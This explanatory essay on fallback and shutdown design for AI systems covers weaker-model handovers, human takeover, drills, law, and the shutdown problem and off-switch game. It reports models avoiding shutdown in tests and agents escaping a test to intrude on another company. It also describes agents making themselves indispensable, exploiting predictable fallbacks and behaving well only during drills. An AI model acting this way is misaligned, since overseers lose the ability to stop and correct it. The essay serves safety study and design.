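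During training, Anthropic limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills, such as making code run faster on AI chips. It says the model is roughly level with Opus 5.5 in this area. There is no need for a classifier to block a skill the model lacks, but legitimate users lose the skill too, and an exemption can't restore it.

### When the weaker model cannot cope

Fable's fallback is simple because either model can answer most questions without anything going wrong during the switch. In their 2025 paper for Google DeepMind, Shah and colleagues point out that this approach fails for an agent in the middle of a complicated task, because the stronger agent may have created a situation that the weaker one can't manage or even wind down safely.

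Suppose the clinic's agent replaces a fixed daily timetable with one that it changes every few minutes, reassigning staff, rooms and patients to fit in more appointments. At midday the monitor switches to a weaker model. The weaker model can't keep up with the changes, and it can't go back to the fixed timetable because the agent has deleted it. Patients miss urgent treatment, even though the agent wasn't trying to make itself indispensable and each of its changes was an improvement.

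The capability gap between a model and its weaker fallback may be widest on the tasks where it matters most. Anthropic says that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows with task length and complexity. Long, complex tasks also leave the most unfinished work for a replacement to understand.

The remedy is to apply the shield's rule with the weaker model as the fallback. The monitor should allow the stronger agent to take an action only if the weaker model could still take over safely afterwards. The clinic's agent could rearrange appointments as long as it kept an up-to-date fixed timetable that the weaker model could return to, but it could not delete that timetable, even if deleting it would help with the task.

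Engineers can test how far those states extend by running the stronger agent in a simulated clinic, switching to the weaker model at random moments, and counting how often a patient would have come to harm. If 300 such switches cause no harm, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of harm from similar switches is below 1 per cent. They should also test the moments that seem worst, since a random sample may contain none of them.

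Under this rule, if the weaker model can handle very little, the stronger one is allowed to do very little, just as the robot Hopper's weak backup kept its learned policy from ever acting. The clinic can loosen this limit by giving the fallback a smaller job. A weaker model that only has to cancel routine appointments, keep the urgent ones and call a human can take over in far more situations than one that has to run the whole day's schedule.

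The stronger agent can also leave notes for its replacement, but the monitor switched because nobody trusts that agent any more, so the notes may be wrong or misleading. The weaker model should be able to check them against the clinic's own records or do its job without them.

### Handing over to a human

A human operator may understand a situation that no available model can handle safely. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch and Krueger (2020) suggest that a safe shutdown should leave the system in a state from which a human controller can proceed safely. An AI that lets go of the controls of a moving car does not do this.

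This test is easier to pass than the one for a safe-to-stop state, because the human may act to prevent harm. But it depends on how quickly the human can act. A handover works only if

time the system stays safe unattended > time for the human to notice, understand and act

Suppose an AI controls the cooling of the clinic's vaccine store, which stays cold enough for 40 minutes without any adjustment. The technician on call takes 10 minutes to see an alarm, 15 to reach the store and 5 to work out what the AI has changed. The handover therefore takes 30 minutes, and the vaccines survive. On a hot day, when the store stays cold for only 25 minutes, the same handover is too slow and the vaccines spoil. The monitor then has to call the technician earlier, while the AI is still controlling the cooling adequately, or use another fallback.

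Plans need to allow for slow responses as well as the usual response time. If the technician takes 30 minutes for 95 per cent of handovers and two hours for the other 5 per cent, the slow ones fail even in mild weather. With 20 handovers a year, that is about one ruined store a year.

Many handovers may also happen at once. Suppose one technician looks after 30 clinics remotely and needs 5 minutes for each. If a faulty update triggers every monitor at once, the last clinic waits 2 hours and 25 minutes for help to begin. Waymo's cars ran into a similar backlog during the San Francisco blackout. There must be enough operators to handle the largest plausible simultaneous failure, or each system must stay safe for as long as the queue might last.

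People may fail to act even when they are present and have a clearly marked stop button. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes the death of a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026 and was caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The hazard was plain, and using the button required no expertise or permission. An operator who has to recognise an AI's subtle mistakes has a harder job, and should have explicit responsibility for stopping the AI.

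A weaker model can run the system until the human is ready to take over. In the vaccine store, a simple controller that holds the temperature roughly steady for an hour would be enough, even if it could not run the store for a week. The designers then need to verify it only for that hour, starting from the states in which it might take over.

### What the theory of asking for help guarantees

An agent can also hand over a single decision instead of the whole task. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), shows when such an agent can learn safely. Ordinary learning theory lets an agent try everything and learn from its mistakes, which doesn't work if a single mistake is irreparable.

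In their setting, the agent faces one situation after another, for *T* rounds. In each round it either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff of an action is the chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe. The chance of getting through all *T* rounds is therefore the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

where μₜ is the payoff in round *t*. The agent's regret is how far this product falls below the one the mentor would have achieved by making every decision. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with a probability of 99 per cent and the agent does so with a probability of 97 per cent, the regret is 0.02.

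Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar situations. If it copies the mentor's action from one situation in another, the extra risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two. The agent can therefore act alone in familiar situations and ask the mentor in unfamiliar ones.

Their first result is that, in general, an agent either has to keep asking for help with a fixed share of its decisions forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If it keeps meeting situations unlike any earlier one, past answers don't help, and each decision it makes on its own adds to the total risk.

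The positive result also assumes that the mentor follows a policy from a family simple enough to learn in the standard theory. For such mentors, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for which both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help approach zero as *T* grows, so over a long enough run the agent is almost as safe as the mentor.

The guarantee depends on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe 10 per cent of the time, so would an agent with no regret. The guarantee also applies only over long runs, so the agent may still ask many questions in its first month. The total number of questions can keep rising even as the agent asks less often.

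More importantly for fallbacks, the theory assumes a mentor who is always available and answers before the agent has to act. In practice, asking helps only if the agent can wait safely, and a question about a half-finished deletion may come too late. The algorithm also follows a fixed rule for when to ask, whereas language-model agents that rely on their own judgement often carry on when they should ask, as the tests with paired tasks showed.

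### Lost skill and practice drills

The theory assumes that the mentor's ability stays the same, but it can decline as the agent needs less help. Suppose an agent asks the clinic's staff ten questions a day in its first month and one a week after a year. The staff now handle few cases themselves, mostly unusual ones. When the monitor hands them the whole task, they may take longer and make more mistakes than they would have before the AI arrived. New employees may never have done the work.

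The clinic can prepare with monthly drills. On a day when the AI is working normally, the staff could switch it off for an hour and run the appointments by hand. This keeps them in practice and lets the clinic measure the response time that the monitor relies on. It can also reveal hidden dependence on the AI, such as the only list of patients' phone numbers being stored in its system. If something goes wrong, the staff can end the drill and switch the AI back on, which they might not dare to do in a real emergency.

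Twelve successful drills in a year are weak evidence that the fallback is reliable, because the chance of failure could still be as high as 22 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Announced drills at quiet times also make staff look faster than they would be at three in the morning. Designers should vary the time of drills, hold some without warning where that is safe, and base the trigger on the slower results.

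Even with practice, the staff may not be able to match the AI's output. If the AI handles 600 appointments a day and the staff can handle 100, the clinic needs to decide beforehand which 100 to prioritise. A drill can test whether those priorities work. If there are more urgent cases than the staff can handle, the clinic has to hire more staff, keep a weaker model ready, or give the AI less of the work.

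### Requiring providers to keep a fallback ready

One proposal would legally require AI providers to prepare weaker fallback models, much as hospitals must have backup power. Providers would choose and test a substitute for each important use, and be able to switch customers to it quickly in an emergency. Suppose a strong model protects a company's computers, and the model's provider learns that copies of the model may be cooperating in an attack. The provider would route the company's requests to an older model, using instructions already adapted to it, while the company called in human security staff.

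The argument for a legal duty to prepare a fallback is that a provider earns money while its model runs but doesn't bear all the harm to society if the model is dangerous. Without a tested substitute, switching the model off could also be so disruptive that nobody dares to do it. Preparing a substitute in advance makes stopping less disruptive, so a provider or government can act on weaker evidence.

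The June suspension of Fable shows how little time there might be to switch to a fallback. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the model down, according to an Axios headline cited by Perez. The order covered only the two new models, so older ones remained available, but customers weren't necessarily ready to use them. Developers had to set up Fable's ordinary fallback themselves, and a customer who hadn't done so might discover during an emergency that the older model can't do the job.

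Several details would decide whether such a rule worked:

- A service that can be down for a day needs only a plan, while one that can't be down for a minute needs a substitute already running on spare computers.
- A trick that gets past the strong model's safeguards may work on the weaker one too.
- If the problem affects several generations of models, the last trustworthy one may be too old to be useful, and the fallback may have to be ordinary software or people.
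- A provider can switch off a model on its own servers, but not copies that other people have downloaded.

The rule would be most valuable for services whose loss could hurt people. It would matter less for a service like an AI tutor, which a pupil can do without for an afternoon.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act partly addresses fallbacks for high-risk systems, a legal category that includes some systems used in critical infrastructure and hiring. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it through a stop button "or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". A bare power switch would therefore be hard to defend on a system that is holding back a danger. The Act also lists redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to meet its robustness requirement, but it does not oblige every provider to have a substitute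 ready.

Perez, a law professor, objects that rules like the Act's rarely specify who may stop a system, when they may do it, what counts as a safe state, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. In a survey of 40 legal and policy instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may restart.

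Perez also had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. Of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis, around 80 per cent involved no stop. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly the legal authority to order it, while for physical harms and AI agents it was mostly the technical means. This split suggests that new legal powers alone would do little about agents. The 80 per cent figure is less reliable, because reported incidents are not a random sample and two language models can make the same mistakes.

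Agents are hard to stop partly because no single party controls them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could protect its own servers but could not switch the agents off.

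Perez recommends a duty to maintain the means of stopping an agent at every site where someone could halt it, and emergency powers to order the companies that run the underlying infrastructure to stop one. Regulators and independent evaluators would get enforceable access to the evidence needed to justify a stop. A second layer of safeguards, including backups that don't depend on AI, would deal with stops that fail. Those backups matter for anyone who plans to fall back on a weaker model, because an older model from the same company may share the flaw that made the newer one unsafe.

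The rules for restarting a system are as important as those for stopping it. Fable came back in stages, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the known bypass, but the directive's legal basis was never published and no AI law set the conditions for Fable's return. If the conditions are unclear, operators under commercial pressure may restart a system before anyone has found the fault, or hesitate to stop it because they don't know when they will get it back.

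## AI systems that anticipate being stopped

The choice of fallback may change how an AI system that pursues a goal behaves. If being stopped affects whether the system reaches its goal, its best course of action can depend on when people would stop it and what would happen next. In contrast, a wall stays put whatever fallback engineers choose for a car, so they can measure the car's stopping distance and rely on the result.

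An AI system can learn to avoid being stopped without foresight or a wish to survive. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, trained a program in a gridworld to stand on a particular square, where it earned 10 points per step. Left alone, it earned 9,967 points in a trial of 1,000 steps. When a simulated person began pressing a button to interrupt the program and move it away, it earned 5,655. The program did not adapt, because its training was over. But a program still in training earns more whenever it happens to do something that makes interruptions rarer, and training strengthens behavior that earns more.

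Riedl and Harrison propose connecting the program to a simulation during each interruption, where it goes on earning points, so that being stopped never lowers its score. They also considered giving it points to make up for the lost time, but the right number is hard to calculate. With too few, the program still has an incentive to avoid being stopped, and with too many, it has an incentive to get itself stopped. The simulation hides the effect of a stop only from a program that learns about stops by experience, whereas a language-model agent can learn about its off switch by reading its instructions.

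### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied the difficulty of choosing the right payment in general terms. They consider an agent that maximises the expected value of a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. The agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The shutdown problem is to find a utility function under which the agent:

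- shuts down if someone presses the button;
- has no incentive to prevent the press;
- has no incentive to cause the press;
- builds other agents only if they obey the button too;
- otherwise pursues its normal task.

The obvious design scores the agent on its task if nobody presses the button, and gives it a fixed score for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the task is worth 10 and there is a 50 per cent chance of a press. The agent could lower that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent, but the effort would reduce the value of the task to 9. The table shows its expected score.

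| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 30 | 20 | 11.1 | 27.9 |

The agent leaves the button alone only if the payoff is between 7.75 and 10.25. This range narrows as the programmers become easier to influence, until only a payoff of exactly 10 works. Soares and colleagues consider too high a payoff potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot press the button itself might do harm to get the programmers to press it.

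No fixed payoff stays right for long, because the value of the task changes as the agent works. A method called utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong devised, therefore recalculates it. If *U*_N is the score for the task and *U*_S the score for shutting down properly, the agent that took action *a* receives *U*_S + *f*(*a*) after a press, where

*f*(*a*) = E[ *U*_N | no press, *a* ] − E[ *U*_S | press, *a* ]

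E is the expected value. The agent then expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button, and Soares and colleagues prove that it would not give up any of that score to change the chance of a press.

One flaw in the method is that the formula makes up for any score the agent loses by shutting down badly, so the agent will not do extra work to shut down well. Suppose the agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines obey the shutdown button takes a little extra work. The agent will not do that work, so when someone presses the button, the agent would stop but the machines would keep running.

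The other flaw is that the agent plans as if nobody will press the button. Suppose a coin toss brings it 10 points for heads and none for tails, so the toss is worth 5 on average. If the agent arranges for the button to be pressed whenever the coin lands tails, heads is the only outcome without a press, and the formula values the plan at 10. The agent therefore has a reason to get itself shut down whenever it has bad luck.

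A later variant, causal indifference, deals with the first flaw. It has the agent prepare for both possible instructions while ignoring any influence it has over which one it receives. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) shows that such an agent avoids building helpers that cannot be stopped, but still has no incentive to tell people what they need to know to decide whether to stop it. Some of the difficulty may be unavoidable. According to a theorem in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), no single reward function can meet all of Soares and colleagues' criteria across a class of environments in which the agent can shut down or tamper with its own reward. The theorem rules out only agents that rely on a single reward function, which is a common design.

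*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes an agent that prefers one course of events to another only if both last equally long. The agent therefore has no reason to give up anything to run longer. Thornley argues that it would still be useful because it does as well as it can for however long it runs.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a longer run is often worth having. In a gridworld example, an agent can collect more coins by extending the game from two steps to five. An agent with no preference about length chooses at random between a short game and a long one, however many coins the long one offers. The clinic would not want a records agent that was indifferent between finishing the migration and ending it halfway. Such an agent would also need a separate reason to keep the system in a state where stopping is safe.

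### Whether real systems have this incentive

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real systems from the theory. An agent may prefer to carry on, yet prefer to stop once someone asks it to. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement, but drops it when told to. Models predicting that agents will resist being stopped usually leave out this conditional preference. They also leave out the information a request provides. A person who urgently asks an agent to stop probably has evidence that something is wrong.

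In the main experiment that Thorstad reviews, researchers gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the models were told to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers later eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining how to comply.

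Thorstad points out that the experiment used one harmless task and that the problem occurred mostly in one model. The results suggest that designers cannot assume an agent will accept being stopped by default, and that clear instructions remove most of the resistance when little is at stake. They don't show how an agent would act if it had strong reasons to continue.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a toy model in which a learning agent keeps its overseer only while the reward for serving the overseer's requests is at least about 0.82 times the reward it earns for itself at each step. If its own reward grows, the reward for serving the overseer has to grow too. Such an agent treats the overseer only as a source of reward, and it would have a better reason to accept a stop if it also treated the overseer as a source of information.

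### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who knows which case applies will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so letting the person decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A robot whose only aim is to serve the person therefore does best by deferring, even without any reward for obedience.

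In general, the robot's incentive to defer is

Δ = E[ π(*U*) × *U* ] − max( E[*U*], 0 )

where *U* is the value of the action and π(*U*) the chance that the person allows an action of that value. In the example, Δ = 6 − max(−2, 0) = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always makes the right choice, Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad. If the robot is certain, it gains nothing by asking.

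Giving "off" a value of zero is a convention, and it causes no error if every other value is measured from the same point. But if +10 and −20 describe how much better or worse off the person is than in an ordinary week, setting "off" to zero means assuming that the robot's inaction is harmless, which the five premises for a safe stop were meant to establish. If being off leaves the person worse off by 5, deferring is worth only 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. The table shows the effect of larger harms from being off.

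| Cost of being off | Acting at once | Switching off | Deferring | Gain from deferring instead of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | −2 | −5 | 4 | 6 |
| 15 | −2 | −15 | 0 | 2 |
| 20 or more | −2 | −20 or worse | −2 | 0 |

Once being off is as bad as the worst action the robot could take, an informed person gains nothing by pressing the switch, even if the robot is perfectly obedient and the switch works.

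### What the human has to know

The result depends on a person who knows what the action is worth and chooses accordingly. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is helpful or harmful, and being off is harmless. Deferring is then worth 6 − 14*e*, or 4.6 if the person is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Deferring is the best option until the error rate reaches about 43 per cent. Beyond that, the robot switches itself off because it expects the action to do harm on average.

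A robot that expects its action to do good is more worrying, because if it doesn't defer, it acts. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) describes an assistant that considers booking a hotel for its user. It believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking an infallible user is worth 40.5, since it avoids the one case in ten in which she would dislike the hotel. If the assistant thinks there is more than about a 1.2 per cent chance that her answer will be misleading, it expects to do better by booking without asking.

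The assistant may be right about the hotel, but an outside observer couldn't tell it apart from one with badly mistaken beliefs about its user. The off-switch game was attractive because designers can't write down people's preferences correctly. Neth argues that they can't correctly specify the robot's initial beliefs about those preferences either, and the robot's willingness to defer depends on those beliefs once misleading answers are possible.

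Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss fallible people too. They think it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², they show that

Δ = *σ*² E[π′] − |*μ*| Pr(correction)

Here π′ measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises, and a correction is any choice that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's choices track the action's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if presses were unrelated to the action's value.

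Designers can make a robot more willing to defer by making it less certain about what people want, but a robot that is less certain than its evidence justifies is also less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reports the same tradeoff, in which a robot that always asks is too inefficient. However, *The AI Off-Switch Problem as a Signalling Game* (Benavoli and colleagues, 2025) models a person of limited rationality and finds that an AI leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

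An AI that serves a person's interests may avoid shutdown when it knows something the person does not, even if the person reasons perfectly. Suppose the AI has seen a test result showing that its action is worth +10. The person has not seen it, still expects −2, and would switch the AI off. Deferring is then worth 0 and acting is worth 10, so the AI acts without asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that the best joint strategy in such cases sometimes has the AI avoid shutdown. Letting the two communicate more never makes the best joint outcome worse, but if they can still exchange only a limited amount, the extra communication can make the AI defer less.

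Neth adds that a robot may not value information. The proof assumes that the robot maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Designers may prefer a robot that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such a robot sometimes avoids information because it might be misleading. Exact updating also takes too long to compute in complex problems. These objections show that the proof doesn't cover the machines people are likely to build, but not that robots will usually refuse to defer. A fallback should therefore not depend on the AI's consent.

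### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt start from the behaviour that people want and ask what it would guarantee. In their model, a person decides whether to request a shutdown, and the AI can influence both that decision and whether the shutdown happens. They call an AI shutdown instructable if three things are true:

- It is obedient, so it always shuts down when the person requests it, along with any other agents it has started.
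- It ensures vigilance, so the person always requests a shutdown when the available information implies that continuing would be worse than stopping.
- It is cautious, so shutting it down leaves the person no worse off on average than a neutral level of utility.

Obedience means that the system is certain to shut down when asked, or P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1, where *H* = 0 is the request, *S* = 0 is the shutdown, and "do" means that the request is imposed regardless of what would normally cause it. Caution means that the person's expected utility would be at least neutral if the system shut down, or E[*U* if *S* = 0] ≥ 0, where *U* is the person's utility and 0 is the neutral level.

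Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable AI is beneficial, meaning that the person's expected utility is at least 0. The person requests a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and the AI obeys, so it continues only when that is at least as good as stopping. The person therefore does at least as well as if the AI always shut down, and the caution condition requires that always shutting down give an expected utility of at least 0.

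Without caution, the last step fails. Suppose a clinic's scheduling AI has deleted the fixed timetable, and the staff can no longer run the appointments without it. Compared with never having had the AI, letting it continue does patients 10 units of harm and stopping it does 30, so a vigilant manager lets it run. The AI has never disobeyed or deceived anyone, yet the clinic is worse off than if it had never had it. Carey and Everitt describe this as a loophole that lets an AI avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

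An AI is shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever continuing would be worse, whether or not the person asks. Such an AI needs less supervision than an obedient one, and if it is also cautious, it is guaranteed to be beneficial. But it can leave the person without control. In Carey and Everitt's example, a chatbot manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, then does the opposite, and so stops exactly when it should. If the user comes to value simply being obeyed, the same chatbot leaves them worse off than a shutdown would, whereas an obedient chatbot would adapt.

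Caution resembles the safe-to-stop rule but is weaker, because it constrains only the average outcome of stopping. If a stop is worth +2 in nine cases out of ten and −10 in the tenth, the average is +0.8 and the AI counts as cautious. A monitor that checks each state would keep the AI out of the tenth case. The definitions also use the person's true utility, which nobody can write down. If engineers had it, they could tell the AI to maximise it. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as penalties for large or irreversible effects, but the guarantee requires an overseer who is certain to be vigilant, and no real overseer is.

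### Making shutdown the goal

To address the usual worry that an AI will resist shutdown, *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes making shutdown the AI's main goal. Its everyday work is a secondary goal, which it pursues when it cannot shut itself down. The AI runs inside two barriers, with a simple off switch between them. The outer barrier is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak enough that any capability that would worry the designers would let the AI through. An ordinary AI cannot reach the switch and does its work, while an unexpectedly powerful one shuts itself down.

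Goldstein and Robinson (2024) developed the idea earlier in *Shutdown-seeking AI*. They argue that an AI that seeks its own shutdown need not manipulate people into shutting it down, which Soares and colleagues saw as a danger if the payoff for being shut down is too high. In Conitzer's version, a capable AI can reach the switch directly and has little reason to involve anyone else.

Conitzer states four assumptions under which the scheme would prevent people from ever creating a dangerous AI:

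- Every dangerous set of capabilities is preceded by a weaker set that is enough to reach the switch.
- Developers build and test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That AI does press the switch at once.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

The proof is that a dangerous AI could come only after a weaker one had already shut itself down and ended the work. Conitzer calls the assumptions strong and expects each to be hard to satisfy. Designers may overlook a dangerous capability. Training may produce an AI that pursues its goal only in tests, or one that finishes its other work before shutting down. An AI might also reason that it should help similar AIs shut down first. And developers who want a useful product may respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner barrier until the AI stops escaping, which removes the safeguard.

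Two of Conitzer's other concerns affect fallbacks. The AI might waste effort looking for the switch, though Conitzer thinks designers could make it worthwhile to give up quickly. More seriously, people might come to depend on an AI that finds the switch only after years of service. The AI, or a change in the world, then determines when the fallback takes over. Conitzer suggests using puzzles that an AI solves either immediately or never, which makes late shutdowns less likely. The system must still be safe to stop at any time, because people don't control when it stops.

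### An AI that makes stopping costly

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind name two incentives that matter even if the stop works. Caution guards against the first. An agent planning to take an unsafe action later has a reason to create a state in which stopping it would do great harm.

The switching rule shows how much the agent could gain from this. When stopping is harmless, the clinic's monitor stops the agent once the chance of losing the records exceeds 0.01 per cent. If the expected harm of a stop rises to £50,000, the threshold rises to about 5 per cent, so the monitor lets the agent continue even when the chance of losing the records is 1 per cent. The agent gains this freedom without doing anything that the monitor would detect as resistance.

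The safe-to-stop rule blocks an action for its effect on the harm that stopping the agent would cause, so nobody has to prove that the agent intended that effect. A scheduling agent that only aimed to fit in more patients could leave a clinic just as dependent on it as one that was trying to avoid being stopped. Under this rule, an agent gains nothing by trying to become indispensable through actions that the monitor checks.

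However, the rule has to count the total increase in the cost of stopping. If each of 500 actions adds £100, no single action looks important, but together they add £50,000. Comparing each state only with the one before would miss this, so the monitor should compare the cost of stopping now with the cost before the agent started. The comparison also needs to include changes in people's habits. If a receptionist no longer keeps a paper list, stopping the agent costs more, but this change doesn't appear in the agent's commands.

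### An AI that reaches its goal through the fallback

The other incentive arises when an agent can predict what the fallback will do. Shah and colleagues note that a powerful agent might then reach its goal either by its own action or through the fallback. If a monitor blocks a proposal with probability *q*, the agent's expected gain from making it is

(1 − *q*)*v* + *q f*

where *v* is what the agent gains if the proposal goes through and *f* what it gains from the fallback.

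Suppose a training reward has taught the clinic's agent to maximise the number of bookings. An overfull Thursday is worth 10 to it and a reasonable Thursday 6, and the monitor blocks nine overfull schedules out of ten. If a blocked schedule leaves Thursday empty, the fallback's value to the agent, *f*, is 0. Proposing the overfull schedule is then worth 1, so the agent does better with the reasonable one. But if the fallback is a weaker model that accepts every request in the queue, and the agent has filled the queue, *f* is 10. Proposing the overfull schedule is then worth 10, however good the monitor is. The agent does better with the reasonable schedule only if *f* is below about 5.6.

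The clinic can lower *f* by having the fallback work from its own records instead of the agent's queue, and by applying the same check to the fallback's actions as to the agent's, because an overfull Thursday is just as unsafe when the weaker model proposes it.

Inaction is harder to exploit than most fallbacks because it makes no choices that an agent could steer, but it can still serve some goals. An agent rewarded for having few recorded complaints benefits if a stop leaves new complaints unrecorded. A stop can also trigger something the agent has already prepared, such as a reaction that overheats unless it is controlled. For every fallback, including inaction, designers should therefore ask what it would cause from each state the monitor allows, and who or what would benefit.

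### Designing for a system that can plan

A correct shield already accounts for a planning agent, because its proof covers every action the task policy might propose, whether by accident or on purpose. The agent's planning matters when the shield has errors. If the monitor misjudges one state in 10,000, an agent with no interest in that state will seldom reach it, but an agent that gains from it may go there whenever it can. Random tests of a fallback therefore bound the risk only for an agent whose choices don't depend on where the fallback is weak.

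Soares and colleagues conclude that restraining an agent that has an incentive to get around the restraint is unwise, and that designers should remove the incentive instead. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, so designers have to both restrain the agent and try to remove the incentive. They can avoid training rewards that the agent loses when someone stops it, and avoid rewarding a stop so much that the agent would seek one. They can choose fallbacks that give the agent nothing it could not get by behaving well. They can also give the person in charge of stopping the agent a source of information that does not pass through it.

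Periodic drills help with the first of Shah and colleagues' problems and also prepare staff for a handover. Suppose the clinic has decided that a stop may cost at most £10,000, and that growing reliance on the AI adds £3,000 to the cost each month. Monthly drills would reveal the breach in the fourth month, when a stop costs £12,000, while a yearly drill would reveal it only once the cost had reached £36,000. The clinic can also compare the measured cost with the cost the monitor predicted. If they differ, the monitor's model has left something out, and the clinic can correct it before an emergency.

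The drills have to begin early, while stopping the AI causes little disruption. If the clinic waits until a stop would endanger patients, the drills become dangerous, and the manager has a good reason to cancel them.

Drills do little about an agent that could reach its goal through the fallback, and each drill makes the fallback easier to predict by showing how it behaves. A drill also measures how much harm stopping would do only at the time of the drill, and an agent that can tell when a drill is likely may leave the clinic in a better state then than at other times. Holding drills without warning reduces this problem. The safe-to-stop check reduces it further because the monitor applies it before every action, so the agent has no untested periods in which to leave the clinic in a worse state.
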